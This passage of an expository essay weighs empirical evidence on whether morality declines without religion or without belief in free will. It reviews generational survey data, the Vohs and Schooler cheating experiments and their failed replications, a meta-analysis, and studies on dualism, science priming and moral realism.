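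Secular traditions can teach that belief too. Trueblood considered the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn an excellent spokesman for the other side, and quoted him as saying that people made whatever justice and generosity they have, and will have to make any more themselves. Trueblood objected that abstract ideals don't move people, and that the defeat of humane Germans proved it. But most Germans still belonged to a church when Hitler came to power, so Germany is a poor example of a people without religion. Trueblood could reply that their faith was only nominal, but he would then need a way to recognise real faith other than by its success in resisting Hitler.

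Trueblood also put the burden of proof on Meiklejohn, because there was so little evidence that a civilization could last without belief in God. This was a reasonable position in 1944. Since then, several largely secular generations have grown up in northern Europe.

### How religion fades between generations

To test the prediction, researchers need to know when religion declined in a society. Jörg Stolz, Conrad Hackett and two colleagues studied this timing in 2025, using Pew surveys taken in 111 countries and territories between 2008 and 2023. As Hackett explains in *How religion declines around the world* (2025), they compared adults under 40 with older adults on three measures: whether they regularly attend services, consider religion very important, and identify with a religion. They propose that each generation gives up the most demanding parts of religion first, so attendance declines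 before importance, and importance before belonging.

Senegal is at an early stage. Weekly attendance at services is 78% among older adults and 14 points lower among younger adults, but nearly everyone of any age is Muslim and considers religion very important. The United States is at the middle stage, and younger adults there score lower than older adults on attendance, importance and identification. Denmark is at the late stage. Attendance and importance are low at every age, but identification is still falling. 79% of older Danes belong to a religion, and the share is 26 points lower among those under 40.

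The whole process often takes 200 years, according to the University of Oxford's *Global study uncovers common three-stage sequence in religious decline*. Nobody has surveyed a country for that long, so Stolz and his colleagues inferred the sequence from differences between age groups in countries at different stages. Some of those differences may shrink as young people age. Some countries also don't fit the sequence. Russia, Georgia and other post-communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim majorities have had nationalist religious revivals, and young Israelis are about as religious as their elders because many have Orthodox or ultra-Orthodox parents.

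If the sequence is right, a society loses its religion gradually, and the date of the loss depends on which part of religion is thought to support morality. If it is attending services, Danes lost that support generations ago, but if it is religious identity, most older Danes still have it. Anyone predicting when values will decline therefore has to choose which loss to count from, and the choice can move the date by a century. The researchers did not measure belief in God, although the cut-flower argument is mainly about that belief.

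### Comparing grandparents with grandchildren

The cut-flower argument predicts that concern for others will fall along with religion, and that the grandchildren of believers will have less of it than the children. *Religiosity Decline in Europe* (Koscielniak, Bojanowska and Gasiorowska, 2022) provides a rough test, using European Social Survey answers from 224,314 people in 15 European countries between 2002 and 2019. Participants read short descriptions of people and rated from 1 to 6 how much each resembled them. The self-transcendence score combines benevolence (care for people one knows) and universalism (concern for everyone). Conservation covers values such as security and tradition, and self-enhancement covers power and achievement. The religiosity score combines self-rated religiousness, attendance and prayer, with zero close to the overall average.

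| Years of birth | Religiosity | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–1945 | 0.33 | 4.90 | 4.57 | 3.25 |
| 1946–1964 | 0.03 | 4.92 | 4.31 | 3.36 |
| 1965–1976 | −0.10 | 4.91 | 4.20 | 3.56 |
| 1977–1997 | −0.19 | 4.91 | 4.12 | 3.81 |
| After 1997 | −0.20 | 4.95 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

Religiosity fell by more than half a standard deviation between the oldest and youngest groups, while self-transcendence hardly moved. The small difference between the oldest and the youngest has an effect size of about *d* = 0.07, in the direction of more concern for others. Conservation values fell considerably, by about *d* = 0.6. (The researchers' description of their scoring also counts tradition toward self-transcendence. If they did this, falling respect for tradition may have hidden a rise in benevolence and universalism.)

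The rise in self-enhancement is weak support for the cut-flower writers, even if people who care more about power and achievement care less about others. It may reflect age rather than generation, since the youngest participants were teenagers and the oldest were in their seventies on average. When Koscielniak and her colleagues compared people of the same age from different generations, later generations no longer scored significantly higher on self-enhancement. They did score higher on self-transcendence, and even slightly higher on conservation.

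In these comparisons, a difference between 20-year-olds surveyed in 2003 and 20-year-olds surveyed in 2018 might be due to their generations, or to something that changed everyone's answers between those years. The survey also records what people say they value, so it would not show whether a generation that still praises kindness practises it less.

Changes in values may also cause religion to decline. Koscielniak and colleagues proposed that later generations are less religious because they value novelty, pleasure and independence more. Their results support this only weakly. Once they controlled for age, changes in values accounted, on balance, for about a twentieth of the decline in religiosity between generations.

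If secular morality withers with distance from religion, people who never had a religion should be less generous than people who left one. The evidence is mixed. People who never had a religion gave less to charity than former believers in the studies of religious residue, but they did not give less in the Granada games. These results do not distinguish families that gave up religion recently from those that did so long ago. A better test would compare people whose parents left a religion with people whose grandparents left it, and measure their honesty or generosity directly. It would also need people of the same age from families that stayed religious, because a decline that also appeared among them could not come from losing religion.

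### East Germany, Czechia and Estonia

The prediction also implies that, among otherwise similar places, those that have been secular longest should do worst. Czechia and Estonia are obvious places to test this. Robert Nelson (2015), in *The Secularization Myth Revisited*, cites Pew figures for 2010 showing that 76% of Czechs and 59% of Estonians had no religious affiliation, the highest shares in the world. The former East Germany is also among the least religious parts of Europe, and researchers can compare it with West Germany, which shares its language and most of its history.

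All three were under communist rule for decades, which makes almost any result ambiguous. Communist governments weakened the churches, but they also suppressed independent charities and clubs, recruited informers and taught their own morality in schools. After communism collapsed, many people lost their jobs. If East Germans trusted strangers less than West Germans do, any of these could be the reason. If East Germans behaved just as well as West Germans, a cut-flower writer could say that communism had served as a substitute faith. Trueblood himself described the Soviet system as quasi-religious.

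Comparing formerly communist countries with one another removes part of this problem. Poland and Czechia both had communist governments, but Poland remained largely Catholic. If losing religion damages morals, Czechs should be less honest or generous than Poles. The comparison is still imperfect, because many Czechs had left the Catholic Church before the communists took power, partly out of resentment of the Catholic Habsburgs who had ruled them. Whatever made them leave may also have affected their morals.

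Estonians seem to have kept something from their religious past. Nelson quotes the political scientists Norris and Inglehart, whose Estonian colleague joked that Estonians and Russians are all atheists, but he is a Lutheran atheist and the Russians are Orthodox atheists. Norris and Inglehart found the same pattern in international surveys. Only about 5% of Swedes attend church weekly, but Swedes share a distinctive set of values with other historically Protestant countries and differ consistently from historically Catholic ones. This pattern supports the historical part of the cut-flower argument, because religion evidently shaped what secular people value. It also suggests that such values can last for generations among people who don't attend church, though it does not show whether Swedes hold them as firmly as their great-grandparents did.

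### Why people see moral decline

Many people think they can see the withering. Tolstoy thought the disorder was beginning in the 1890s, and Trueblood saw it in the 1940s. In 2024 Shapiro wrote that the death of the flowers had "never been more obvious than this week", because the White House had celebrated a Transgender Day of Visibility on Easter Sunday.

The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert argued in *The illusion of moral decline* (2023) that people would have the impression that morality is declining even if it had not changed. Their explanation combines two biases. People hear mostly bad things about strangers, because news and gossip concentrate on bad behaviour, so the present looks immoral. Unpleasant memories also tend to lose their emotional force faster than pleasant ones, so the past looks better than it did at the time. Someone with both biases will think people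 used to be kinder, regardless of when they live. Mastroianni and Gilbert also examined surveys that had asked people over many years about the moral conduct of those around them, and found that the answers had changed little.

If this explanation is right, a widespread feeling that morals are declining is not evidence that they are. Morals could still decline, and murder rates and experiments with lost wallets could show it, because they do not depend on anyone's memory of the past. Surveys about everyday kindness also reveal little about Trueblood's main worry, which was whether people would defend their values against a fanatical movement.

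### A prediction without a deadline

Trueblood wrote in 1944 that the flowers would die "eventually". In the late 1960s he was still predicting that they would "eventually wither and be discarded", in a passage that *flowers are dead* (2011) reproduces. Shapiro also used the word "eventually" in 2024. If the prediction has no date, its defenders can always say that a peaceful secular society's morality has not withered yet, so evidence could confirm the claim but never refute it.

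The difficulty is easy to see with numbers. Suppose each generation keeps a fixed share, *r*, of its parents' commitment to some value. After *n* generations, the share that remains is

$$\text{share remaining} = r^n$$

If *r*, the share retained from one generation to the next, is 0.5, only about 13% is left after three generations, and any decent survey would detect the loss. If *r* is 0.98, about 94% is left, and the change might well be too small for a survey to detect. The European data are hard to reconcile with rapid decay in concern for others. They cannot rule out very slow decay, but the claim then loses most of its urgency, because a society has centuries to find new support for its values. That support could come from the institutions that seem to do some of what religion used to do.

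Trueblood's version suggests another test. He expected secular values to fail when people with a fierce rival creed attacked them, so decades without such an attack are weak evidence for or against his claim. If secular people resisted such a movement as well as believers did under similar conditions, that would count against the claim. This is a proper test, but opportunities for it are rare, and researchers would have to decide beforehand who counts as a believer.

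Some secular predictions have the same defect. Nelson considers the possibility that the differences between Protestant and Catholic countries will eventually disappear, and calls it an article of "secular religious faith" rather than a scientific finding. The same criticism applies to the prediction that the values themselves will eventually disappear.

### Change and decay

Even a clear fall in some value would not settle whether secular morality withers, because people disagree about which changes are for the worse. Conservation values, such as respect for tradition, have fallen across European generations, while concern for others has not. People who consider respect for tradition central to morality will call this decay, but it may be progress to those who think tradition often protected cruelty.

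According to The European Conservative, the French Catholic philosopher Chantal Delsol argues that a new paganism is replacing Christianity in the West, reversing the change of the fourth century, when Christianity displaced paganism. The magazine's commentator deplores this and lists environmentalism and veganism among the new creeds. But a person who gives up meat for the sake of animals has taken on a moral demand that her Christian grandparents probably never considered. If such cases are typical, people's moral commitments are changing rather than withering.

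A fair test would fix the list of values before looking at the results. Trueblood listed values including individual dignity, freedom of speech, peace and the wrongness of racial discrimination, though he admitted that his contemporaries affirmed the last with some hesitation. American law still allowed racial segregation when he wrote, and has since forbidden it. Trueblood's defenders can point out that ministers such as Martin Luther King Jr. led the campaign, so religious belief was still sustaining these values. A better test of his prediction than the change in the law is therefore how firmly people born since then support racial equality, particularly those whose parents never went to church.

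## Experiments that weaken belief in free will

Researchers cannot randomly assign families to keep or give up religion, so to study whether morality weakens without it, they have to compare people who already differ in their religion. Belief in free will is easier to experiment on, because psychologists can give randomly chosen people an argument against it and see whether they cheat more.

Arguments against free will often start from determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. If determinism is true, a thief's decision to steal followed from causes that existed before he was born. Some philosophers conclude that he cannot deserve to suffer for the theft. Compatibilists reply that he acted freely if he did what he wanted and nobody forced him.

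The philosopher Saul Smilansky thinks that people lack the kind of free will that would make them ultimately responsible for their actions, but that society depends on their believing they have it. He fears that people who gave up the belief would feel less guilt, because they could tell themselves that they could not have acted otherwise. The philosopher Derk Pereboom also denies this kind of free will, but expects that giving up the belief would do more good than harm. He argues that a state could still detain dangerous offenders, much as it quarantines people with dangerous infections without blaming them. It would only have to give up retribution, or making offenders suffer on the grounds that they deserve it. In 2004 the psychologists Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen predicted that neuroscience would gradually lead people to punish to prevent crime rather than for retribution.

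Smilansky mainly fears that people will behave worse, while the other writers hope that they will treat wrongdoers less harshly. Someone who stopped believing in free will might cheat more and punish less, or do neither.

### Two experiments on cheating

Vohs and Schooler (2008), in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, tested whether weakening people's belief in free will makes them more likely to cheat. Some of the 30 undergraduates in the study read a passage by the Nobel Prize-winning biologist Francis Crick claiming that most scientists now recognise free will as an illusion. The others read a passage from the same book about consciousness that did not mention free will. All of them filled in a questionnaire about free will and then did 20 long sums in their heads at a computer. The experimenter told them that, because of a programming fault, the correct answer would appear on the screen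 unless they pressed the space bar. She asked them to solve the sums honestly and said she could not know whether they had pressed it, but the computer secretly counted the presses.

Students who had read the argument against free will let an average of 14 of the 20 answers appear, compared with fewer than 10 in the other group. They also believed less in free will. In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020) later calculated effect sizes of *d* = 0.88 for cheating and *d* = 1.20 for the fall in belief. With about 15 people in each group, the true effect on cheating could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.6.

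In this experiment, doing nothing counted as cheating. A student who merely felt listless after reading Crick would have pressed the space bar less often and so looked dishonest. Vohs and Schooler therefore ran another experiment, with 122 students, in which cheating took some effort. One group spent a minute on each of 15 statements in favour of determinism, such as "Ultimately, we are biological computers". Another group read statements in favour of free will, and a third read neutral facts, for instance about where sugar beets grow.

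These students then worked on 15 problems from practice tests for graduate school, for $1 per correct answer. The experimenter said she had forgotten a meeting and told them to mark their own work, take their money from an envelope and shred their answer sheets. She marked the work of two other groups herself, to show how many problems students really solved. One of these groups had read the statements about determinism, to check whether the statements made people better at logic.

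Students who had read about determinism and paid themselves took more money than the other four groups (*d* = 0.84). Those who had read in favour of free will believed in it more than the neutral group did but took no less money, so strengthening the belief did not make them more honest.

The shredder guaranteed anonymity, but it also meant that the researchers knew only the total each small group of students had taken. One or two greedy students could have produced the result. The published analysis also seems to have counted each student as a separate measurement, although everyone in a small group shared the same average. Vohs and Schooler have since corrected the statistics, and the overall difference among the five experimental groups now narrowly misses statistical significance. The difference between the determinism group and the rest is still significant but weaker, with a *d* of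 about 0.65 instead of 0.84 by the same conversion.

Vohs and Schooler wrote that if messages about determinism make people behave worse, then "identifying approaches for insulating the public against this danger becomes imperative". Other psychologists reported similar effects on other kinds of behaviour. In 2012, Baumeister and Brewer stated in *Believing versus disbelieving in free will* that disbelief had been shown to cause dishonesty, selfishness and aggression, and to make people less helpful and less likely to recycle.

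### Failed replications

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 published studies and found effects that were, on average, half as large as the originals. Vohs and Schooler's study was the most cited of the 100 at the time. For this project, Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla repeated the experiment with the sums. Reading Crick did not change their participants' belief in free will or how much they cheated.

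The replication may have failed because Crick's prose was too difficult or the questionnaire was too unreliable to register a change. Buttrick and colleagues (2020) tested both possibilities in *Many Labs 5*, with 621 participants. Some received the same materials as in the failed replication, and others received an easier text and a better questionnaire. The revisions made no difference. Across both versions, the effect was *d* = 0.06 on belief and *d* = 0.08 on cheating, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

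These two replications count against the idea that reading a few pages of Crick is dangerous. But they provide little evidence about the effects of losing belief in free will, because participants' belief did not fall.

Nadelhoffer and his colleagues ran five studies online, four of them preregistered. In the three that tested cheating, participants solved 15 problems on paper, saw the correct answers and reported how many they got right. The ten who reported the highest scores received a $10 bonus.

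| Participants | Reading material | Fall in belief in free will (*d*) | Correct answers claimed, against free will | Correct answers claimed, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 162 | Statements, 30 seconds each | None (slight rise) | Not tested | Not tested |
| 283 | Crick | 0.01 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| 268 | Crick | 0.17 (not significant) | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| 804 | Statements, one minute each | 0.13 | Not tested | Not tested |
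| 982 | Statements, one minute each | 0.15 | 9.9 | 10.1 |

The study with 982 people is the most informative, because belief in free will fell slightly but detectably and cheating did not rise. In all three tests of cheating, people who had read a text against free will claimed slightly fewer correct answers than the others, although these differences could be due to chance.

Participants at home may pay less attention than students in a laboratory. Nadelhoffer and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check, and they point out that most people who come across arguments against free will probably read them on a computer at home. A more serious weakness is that the online bonus gave participants little reason to tell a modest lie. In the original experiment, students earned a dollar for every extra answer they claimed. Online, someone who raised his score from 9 to 11 still had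 little chance of reaching the top ten and earning the bonus.

According to Nadelhoffer and colleagues, Vohs and Schooler later acknowledged that the link between belief and behaviour was more elusive than they had first assumed. They did so in *Measuring and Manipulating Beliefs and Behaviors Associated with Free Will*, a 2014 chapter they wrote with Nadelhoffer and the philosopher Eddy Nahmias.

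### Blaming a particular person

Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, suggested a reason why such experiments might fail even when belief changes. They had 1,080 people online read 15 statements that either supported determinism or were neutral, and rewrite each in their own words. Afterwards, the determinism group rated their agreement with "I have free will" at an average of 67 out of 100, compared with 83 in the control group.

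About a third of the participants could then anonymously steal up to a dollar from another worker. The rest learned that one worker had stolen 80 cents from another, and either said how much they blamed the thief or took away some of his pay. The determinism group did not differ significantly from the control group in how much they stole, blamed or punished.

When Monroe and Malle had earlier asked people what free will means, most described the ability to make a choice without being coerced. They did not mention the laws of physics or a will that stands outside them. Monroe and his colleagues think people judge a wrongdoer by whether he could choose in this ordinary sense. People blame a driver who hits a pedestrian while looking at his phone, but not one who does so during his first epileptic seizure. A theory about the brain gives them no reason to stop blaming the distracted driver. In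 a further experiment, changing people's general belief in free will again had no effect on blame, but changing how capable of choice the wrongdoer seemed had a strong effect.

If this explanation is right, a judge who says that criminals deserve punishment because they acted of their own free will may be citing a belief that doesn't affect his verdicts. He could become a determinist and sentence people as before, because he would still distinguish a thief from a sleepwalker. This is a milder version of Haidt's point about reasons, since the judge does have a reason for his verdict, but it assumes less than the one he gives.

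The explanation accounts for blame better than it accounts for temptation. Smilansky worries about a person who wants to do something wrong and is looking for an excuse. Such a person may accept determinism only for as long as he needs the excuse. Monroe and colleagues tested this and found no increase in stealing, but with 363 participants they could not have ruled out a small one.

### Pooling 145 experiments

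Schooler later helped conduct a meta-analysis of 145 experiments on weakening belief in free will, 95 of them unpublished. Overall, participants who received an argument against free will believed in it less than the comparison group did (*g* = 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of the comparison group would believe in free will more than the average participant who received the argument.

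This effect depended on the method. A text alone lowered belief by 0.18. Eight experiments that combined a text with statements found a difference of 0.79, but they compared these readers with people who had read arguments in favour of free will, which widens the gap. The difference was 0.38 when researchers asked about free will immediately and 0.21 when participants did another task first, so the effect seems to fade within a single session.

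The researchers then pooled 23 experiments on antisocial behaviour and attitudes, including cheating, aggression, prejudice and unwillingness to help. At first, arguments against free will appeared to make people behave worse by *g* = 0.33. But the large effects came mostly from small experiments, which is a typical sign of publication bias. One way to correct for this is to fit a line through the results:

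$$\text{effect} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{standard error}$$

The standard error measures how imprecise an experiment's estimate is, so it is large when there are few participants. $b_0$ is the effect one would expect from an experiment so large that its standard error was zero. If experiments of all sizes found the same effect, the line would be flat and $b_1$ would be zero. Here $b_1$ was about 3, so an experiment with 15 people per group would typically find an effect about 0.85 standard deviations larger than one with 300 per group. The estimated effect on antisocial behaviour was 0.00 after this correction, and also after a similar one.

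That figure is approximate, because the researchers reported zero whenever a correction would have turned an effect negative. Small experiments can also find larger effects for legitimate reasons. For example, an experimenter who sees students one at a time can make sure they read the text and believe the cover story. The unpublished experiments provide a separate check because they were not subject to selection for publication. Their effect on antisocial behaviour was 0.15 and not significant, compared with 0.50 in the published ones.

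The results for specific kinds of behaviour were no clearer:

| Outcome | Experiments | Effect of arguments against free will (*g*) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 more | 0.12 less to 0.91 more |
| Punishment | 9 | 0.15 less | 0.36 less to 0.07 more |

Neither effect is statistically significant, so the experiments support neither Smilansky's fear nor the hope that people would punish less. Cheating rose by 0.94 in experiments that reliably lowered belief in free will, and by only 0.02 in the others. This difference gives Smilansky weak support, because the 0.94 figure rests on four estimates, three of them from Vohs and Schooler's own paper.

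The researchers also checked whether significant results of every kind, from gratitude to brain activity, had the pattern that real effects produce. They found weak signs of it, but in all but one version of the analysis these disappeared when they removed the strongest result. They concluded that there was no clear evidence either way on whether weakening belief in free will affects behaviour.

### Did the readers change their minds?

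Even the fall in belief may be partly an illusion. *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* (Genschow, Protzko and Braem, 2026) tested how long the fall lasts. The study was a registered report, meaning a journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. In two experiments, people who had read a text against free will still reported believing in it less the next day, and in one of these the difference remained a week later.

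Participants who are surveyed about free will a day after reading an attack on it can easily guess what the researchers are interested in. They may give the answer they think is wanted, or try to be consistent with what they said before. In a third experiment, Genschow and colleagues made sure that participants would not connect the later survey with the session in which they had read the text, and the lasting difference disappeared.

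Earlier results fit the suspicion that participants give the answer they think is wanted. In Nadelhoffer's study of 982 people, agreement with the statement "I have free will" fell by *d* = 0.29, but scores on a longer questionnaire fell by only 0.15. In Monroe's study, the figures were 0.64 and 0.21. Participants can guess the desired answer most easily when the question is blunt. But the statement also repeats the words they have just seen attacked, so it may be the most sensitive measure of a real but short-lived doubt.

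Even a successful manipulation check is hard to interpret, because some participants may report weaker belief in free will only to be cooperative. Those participants would have no reason to behave differently, since their belief would not have changed. A researcher who sees reported belief fall and honesty stay the same therefore can't safely conclude that honesty does not depend on the belief.

### How many people an experiment would need

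Suppose that the fall of 0.29 standard deviations is entirely real. How much more cheating should it cause? The answer depends on how strongly belief and conduct are related. A correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Crone and Levy (2018), in *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?*, cite an earlier study in which belief in free will correlated with helpfulness at about 0.3. If the relationship with honesty is equally strong, the expected effect on conduct is

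$$d = 0.29 \times 0.3 \approx 0.09$$

An experiment's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of people they need in each of two groups is then roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the usual standard of significance and 0.84 from the 80%. An effect of 0.09 (0.087 before rounding) requires about 2,100 people per group. If the correlation is only 0.1, the expected effect is 0.029, and each group needs about 18,700 people. Nadelhoffer's largest study had 491 per group. It would have missed an effect of 0.087 about seven times in ten, and belief fell by only about half as much in that study as in this example.

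This calculation assumes that the text affects conduct only by changing the belief, and that the correlation exists because the belief influences conduct. The first assumption could fail if the text also put people in a bad mood, and Monroe's participants reported slightly more negative feelings after reading about determinism. The second could fail if, for example, a strict upbringing makes people both honest and inclined to believe in free will. In that case the true effect would be even smaller than the calculation suggests.

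By the same reasoning, Vohs and Schooler's results look like an unreliable guide to what such texts usually do. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, a fall in belief of 0.29 cannot raise cheating by more than 0.29 through the belief alone. An effect of 0.88 requires a much larger fall in belief, which occurred among their 30 students but in none of the large replications.

The failed replications are therefore good evidence against a large effect of reading about determinism, but almost no evidence against the small effect that one should have expected. They tested the effect of briefly weakening a belief that most participants probably still held afterwards. Becoming convinced over several years that nobody is ever responsible for anything is a much greater change, and no experiment has produced it.

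### People who doubt free will all the time

Surveys can reach people who already doubted free will before the study. Crone and Levy ran four online studies with 921 Americans in total, and compared participants' usual belief in free will with how they behaved when money was involved. In three of the studies, participants rolled a die in private, learned which numbers paid best, and reported what they had rolled. Nobody could tell whether a particular person lied, but if sceptics cheated more, they would report the best-paying numbers more often.

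People who believed more strongly in free will did not cheat noticeably less. The correlation between belief and cheating was −0.03, with a plausible range from −0.11 to 0.04. Believers were also no more generous when they divided money between themselves and a charity, and if anything gave slightly less. A single roll of a die is a crude measure of honesty, but it was good enough to detect other differences. People who said that being moral was central to who they are cheated less, with a correlation of −0.16, and were also more generous.

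These figures allow a rough estimate of what a real loss of belief could do. Suppose someone's belief falls by two standard deviations, from fairly firm conviction to fairly firm doubt. If the true correlation is the strongest in Crone and Levy's range, and the belief causes all of it, that person's cheating would rise by about 0.22 standard deviations. That would be noticeable across a whole society, but it is far from the collapse Smilansky feared.

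Levy thinks free will is an illusion. He wrote on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre that concern for maintaining the illusion is overblown, because any benefit of believing in free will must be subtle or limited to particular situations.

However, Crone and Levy did not ask the sceptics whether they had ever believed in free will. Many of the sceptics may have learned to be honest without that belief, like Danes who grew up without religion, so we can learn little from them about someone who relied on the belief for thirty years and then lost it.

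In *Free will beliefs predict attitudes toward unethical behavior and criminal punishment* (2017), Martin, Rigoni and Vohs analysed answers from 65,111 people in 46 countries and found that those who believed more strongly in free will were less tolerant of unethical behaviour and more in favour of severe punishment. Together with Crone and Levy's results, this suggests that free will sceptics condemn wrongdoing less than believers do, but don't do more of it.

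*Free Will Belief Predicts Individual and Societal Punitiveness Across 44 Countries*, a survey of 8,917 people, also found that those with a stronger belief in free will judged offenders more deserving of punishment. Participants read short stories about offences such as lying or selfishness and rated from 1 to 7 how much each person deserved to be punished. In Rationale's *Accepting free will doesn't exist may make us less hateful and ashamed* (2026), one of the researchers describes this survey and two experiments run with the psychologist Brock Bastian.

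In one of these experiments, 260 people wrote about a time when they had hurt someone. Those who then read arguments against free will forgave themselves more readily than those who read that humans have it. In the other, 262 people wrote about someone who had hurt them, and reading the arguments against free will made them more forgiving and less hateful. In both experiments, participants still said that the person responsible was at fault and that people should try not to cause harm. These results are close to what Pereboom hoped for, which was less hatred without a loss of responsibility.

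The forgiveness experiments have the same weaknesses as the ones on cheating. Participants answered questions about forgiveness soon after reading a text that made forgiveness seem reasonable, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected. There was also no neutral text for comparison, so the difference might have arisen because the text in favour of free will made people harsher. After researchers gave professional judges an argument against free will, the judges believed less in free will but did not judge cases differently. People who feel less hatred toward someone who hurt them may still pass the same sentence on a stranger.

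The surveys avoid these problems because nobody had just tried to persuade the participants of anything. But people who believe strongly in free will also tend to be more religious and more conservative, and to think that people generally get what they deserve. Any of these could make them favour harsh punishment, whatever they think about free will.

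## Doubting the soul, the self and moral truth

Scientific materialism, the view that people are wholly physical, seems to threaten other beliefs besides free will. If thoughts are events in the brain, there may be no soul that could exist without a brain. If humans evolved by natural selection, their moral feelings may have spread because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those feelings reflected any moral truth. Some philosophers also deny that anything is really right or wrong, or that a person has a self that lasts from childhood to old age. Psychologists have tested how these doubts affect people's values and conduct, mostly in small experiments with few independent replications.

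### The soul and the body

Preston, Ritter and Hepler (2013), in *Neuroscience and the soul*, ran two experiments on whether neuroscience weakens belief in the soul. Belief weakened when participants learned that brain research explains the mind well, but grew stronger when the researchers emphasised what neuroscience cannot yet explain. People seem to use the soul partly to explain what neuroscience does not, so someone who stops believing in it after reading one confident article may believe again after reading about an unsolved puzzle. Both experiments concern belief, not conduct.

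Forstmann, Burgmer and Mussweiler (2012), in *The mind is willing, but the flesh is weak*, studied how people treat their own bodies. They reasoned that dualists, who think mind and body are separate, may regard the body as a shell and neglect it. In their first experiment, 66 German speakers read a text about either dualism or physicalism, the view that the mind is as physical as the body. Those who read about dualism saw mind and body as further apart (*d* = 0.57) and reported fewer healthy habits, such as going to the gym (*d* = 0.51).

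Two later experiments measured real choices. In one, 33 people entered a lottery for a cookbook. Of the 16 who had read about physicalism, 12 chose a vegetarian or organic cookbook over one on barbecue or desserts, compared with 7 of the 17 who had read about dualism. In the other, 53 students wrote about one of the two ideas just before lunch. Those who wrote about dualism then ate less healthy meals, as judged by a rater who didn't know which group they were in (*d* = 0.56).

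The paper's five studies offer fragile evidence that doubting the soul makes people behave slightly better, at least toward themselves. All five results were very close to the usual threshold of significance, and one narrowly missed it. With samples this small, an effect of the reported size would reach significance only about half the time, so we would expect some of the five studies to fail clearly. None did, which suggests that the published effects are too large.

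The correlation between dualism and poor health habits is more reliable than the experimental results. Burgmer and Forstmann (2018), in *Mind-body dualism and health revisited*, found it again among 304 adults online, with a standardised coefficient of −0.20. They also questioned 313 passers-by in a German city. People at places associated with unhealthy behaviour, such as a fast-food restaurant, were more dualist than people at healthier places, such as a salad bar (*d* = 0.45). However, these people had already eaten, and in one of the 2012 studies, with 29 participants, looking at pictures of food like ice cream made people more dualist. Perhaps eating unhealthy food makes people want to think that their mind is separate from their body.

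Philipp (2017), an independent researcher, obtained similarly mixed results in *Dualistic beliefs effects on health behaviours*. Among 100 randomly selected New Zealanders, dualists rated their own health as poorer. He then ran a preregistered experiment in which young adults thought about dualism or physicalism. He reported that the effect on health behaviour was "less clear" than in the original study.

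### Evolution and science

Many people expect belief in evolution to damage morality. OpenEvo's *It's time to fix evolution's public relations problem* describes a 2003 study in which Brem and colleagues asked American college students whether evolutionary theory makes selfishness and racial discrimination easier or harder to justify, and whether it gives people a greater sense of purpose. Most students expected bad effects. Like the belief that atheists cannot be trusted, this is an expectation about other people and doesn't show how those who accept evolution behave.

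O'Boyle's undergraduate thesis, *Moral Relativism, Religion, Darwinism, and Unethical Behavior* (2018), is a weak test of the expectation. O'Boyle randomly assigned 250 people online to read a passage of about 50 words on evolution, God or the definition of a planet. Participants then said how acceptable they found various dishonest negotiating tactics, and whether they would pay 4 cents for a grocery item that should obviously have cost 4 dollars. The three groups did not differ significantly. The evolution group was slightly more willing to act unethically than the planet group, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much they thought right and wrong vary between people and societies. But most readers probably learned nothing new from the passage on evolution, and O'Boyle did not measure whether it changed their belief in evolution.

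In surveys, people who reject evolution tend to be more prejudiced than people who accept it, the opposite of what Brem's students feared. PsyPost's *People who reject the theory of human evolution* reports that among 3,562 people in Israel, those who rejected evolution were less supportive of peace with the Palestinians and more supportive of expelling Arabs. These are correlations, so they do not show that learning about evolution makes anyone more tolerant.

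Ma-Kellams and Blascovich (2013), in *Does “Science” Make You Moral?*, argued that thinking about science improves people's morals. In three experiments, some participants unscrambled sentences containing words such as "hypothesis" and "laboratory", while others unscrambled neutral sentences. The original article contained several wrong figures, which Ma-Kellams and Blascovich (2014), in *Correction*, put right. The corrected results are as follows:

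| Participants | Measure | Science words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | How wrong a date rape was (1–100) | 96 | 82 |
| 32 | Intention to give blood, donate or volunteer | 4.07 | 2.86 |
| 43 | Dollars kept out of 5 to share with a stranger | 2.24 | 3.04 |

All three differences are statistically significant, but two only barely, and the samples are tiny. Yilmaz and Bahçekapili (2015), in *When Science Replaces Religion*, repeated the date rape experiment with 83 Turkish students and found no significant effect, possibly because about two-thirds of each group gave the highest rating. In a second experiment, with 58 students, science words made people more strongly condemn a driver who abandoned an injured cat, but not a man who kept his friend's winning lottery ticket.

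Yilmaz and Bahçekapili suspected that science words work by reminding people of authority. They gave 177 students words about secular authority, such as "court" and "police", words about analytic thinking, or neutral words. Only the authority words increased condemnation of the driver. If this explanation is right, science can take over some of religion's role as a moral authority, as Norenzayan thinks courts and police have done. But none of these participants read anything that challenged their beliefs, so their situation differs from that of a person who learns from neuroscience that she has no soul.

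### Reminders about moral truth

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that, like 1 + 1 = 2, do not depend on anyone's opinion. Antirealists deny this, though they can still have moral values. In *Moral realism as moral motivation*, Young and Durwin (2012) tested whether this difference affects behaviour by collecting money near Boston subway stations for poor children. Durwin stopped 138 people. He asked some whether they agreed that some things are just morally right or wrong wherever you come from. He asked others whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that there are no absolute right answers to moral questions. A third group heard neither question.

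People who heard the realist question were twice as likely to donate as people in either of the other groups. Durwin knew the hypothesis and might have been more persuasive with some people than with others, but Young and Durwin report the same basic pattern for canvassers who did not know the hypothesis. In their second experiment, 191 people online said how much of $20 they would give to a charity. The averages were $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after an antirealist one and $6.17 after a neutral one, with no significant difference between the antirealist and neutral groups.

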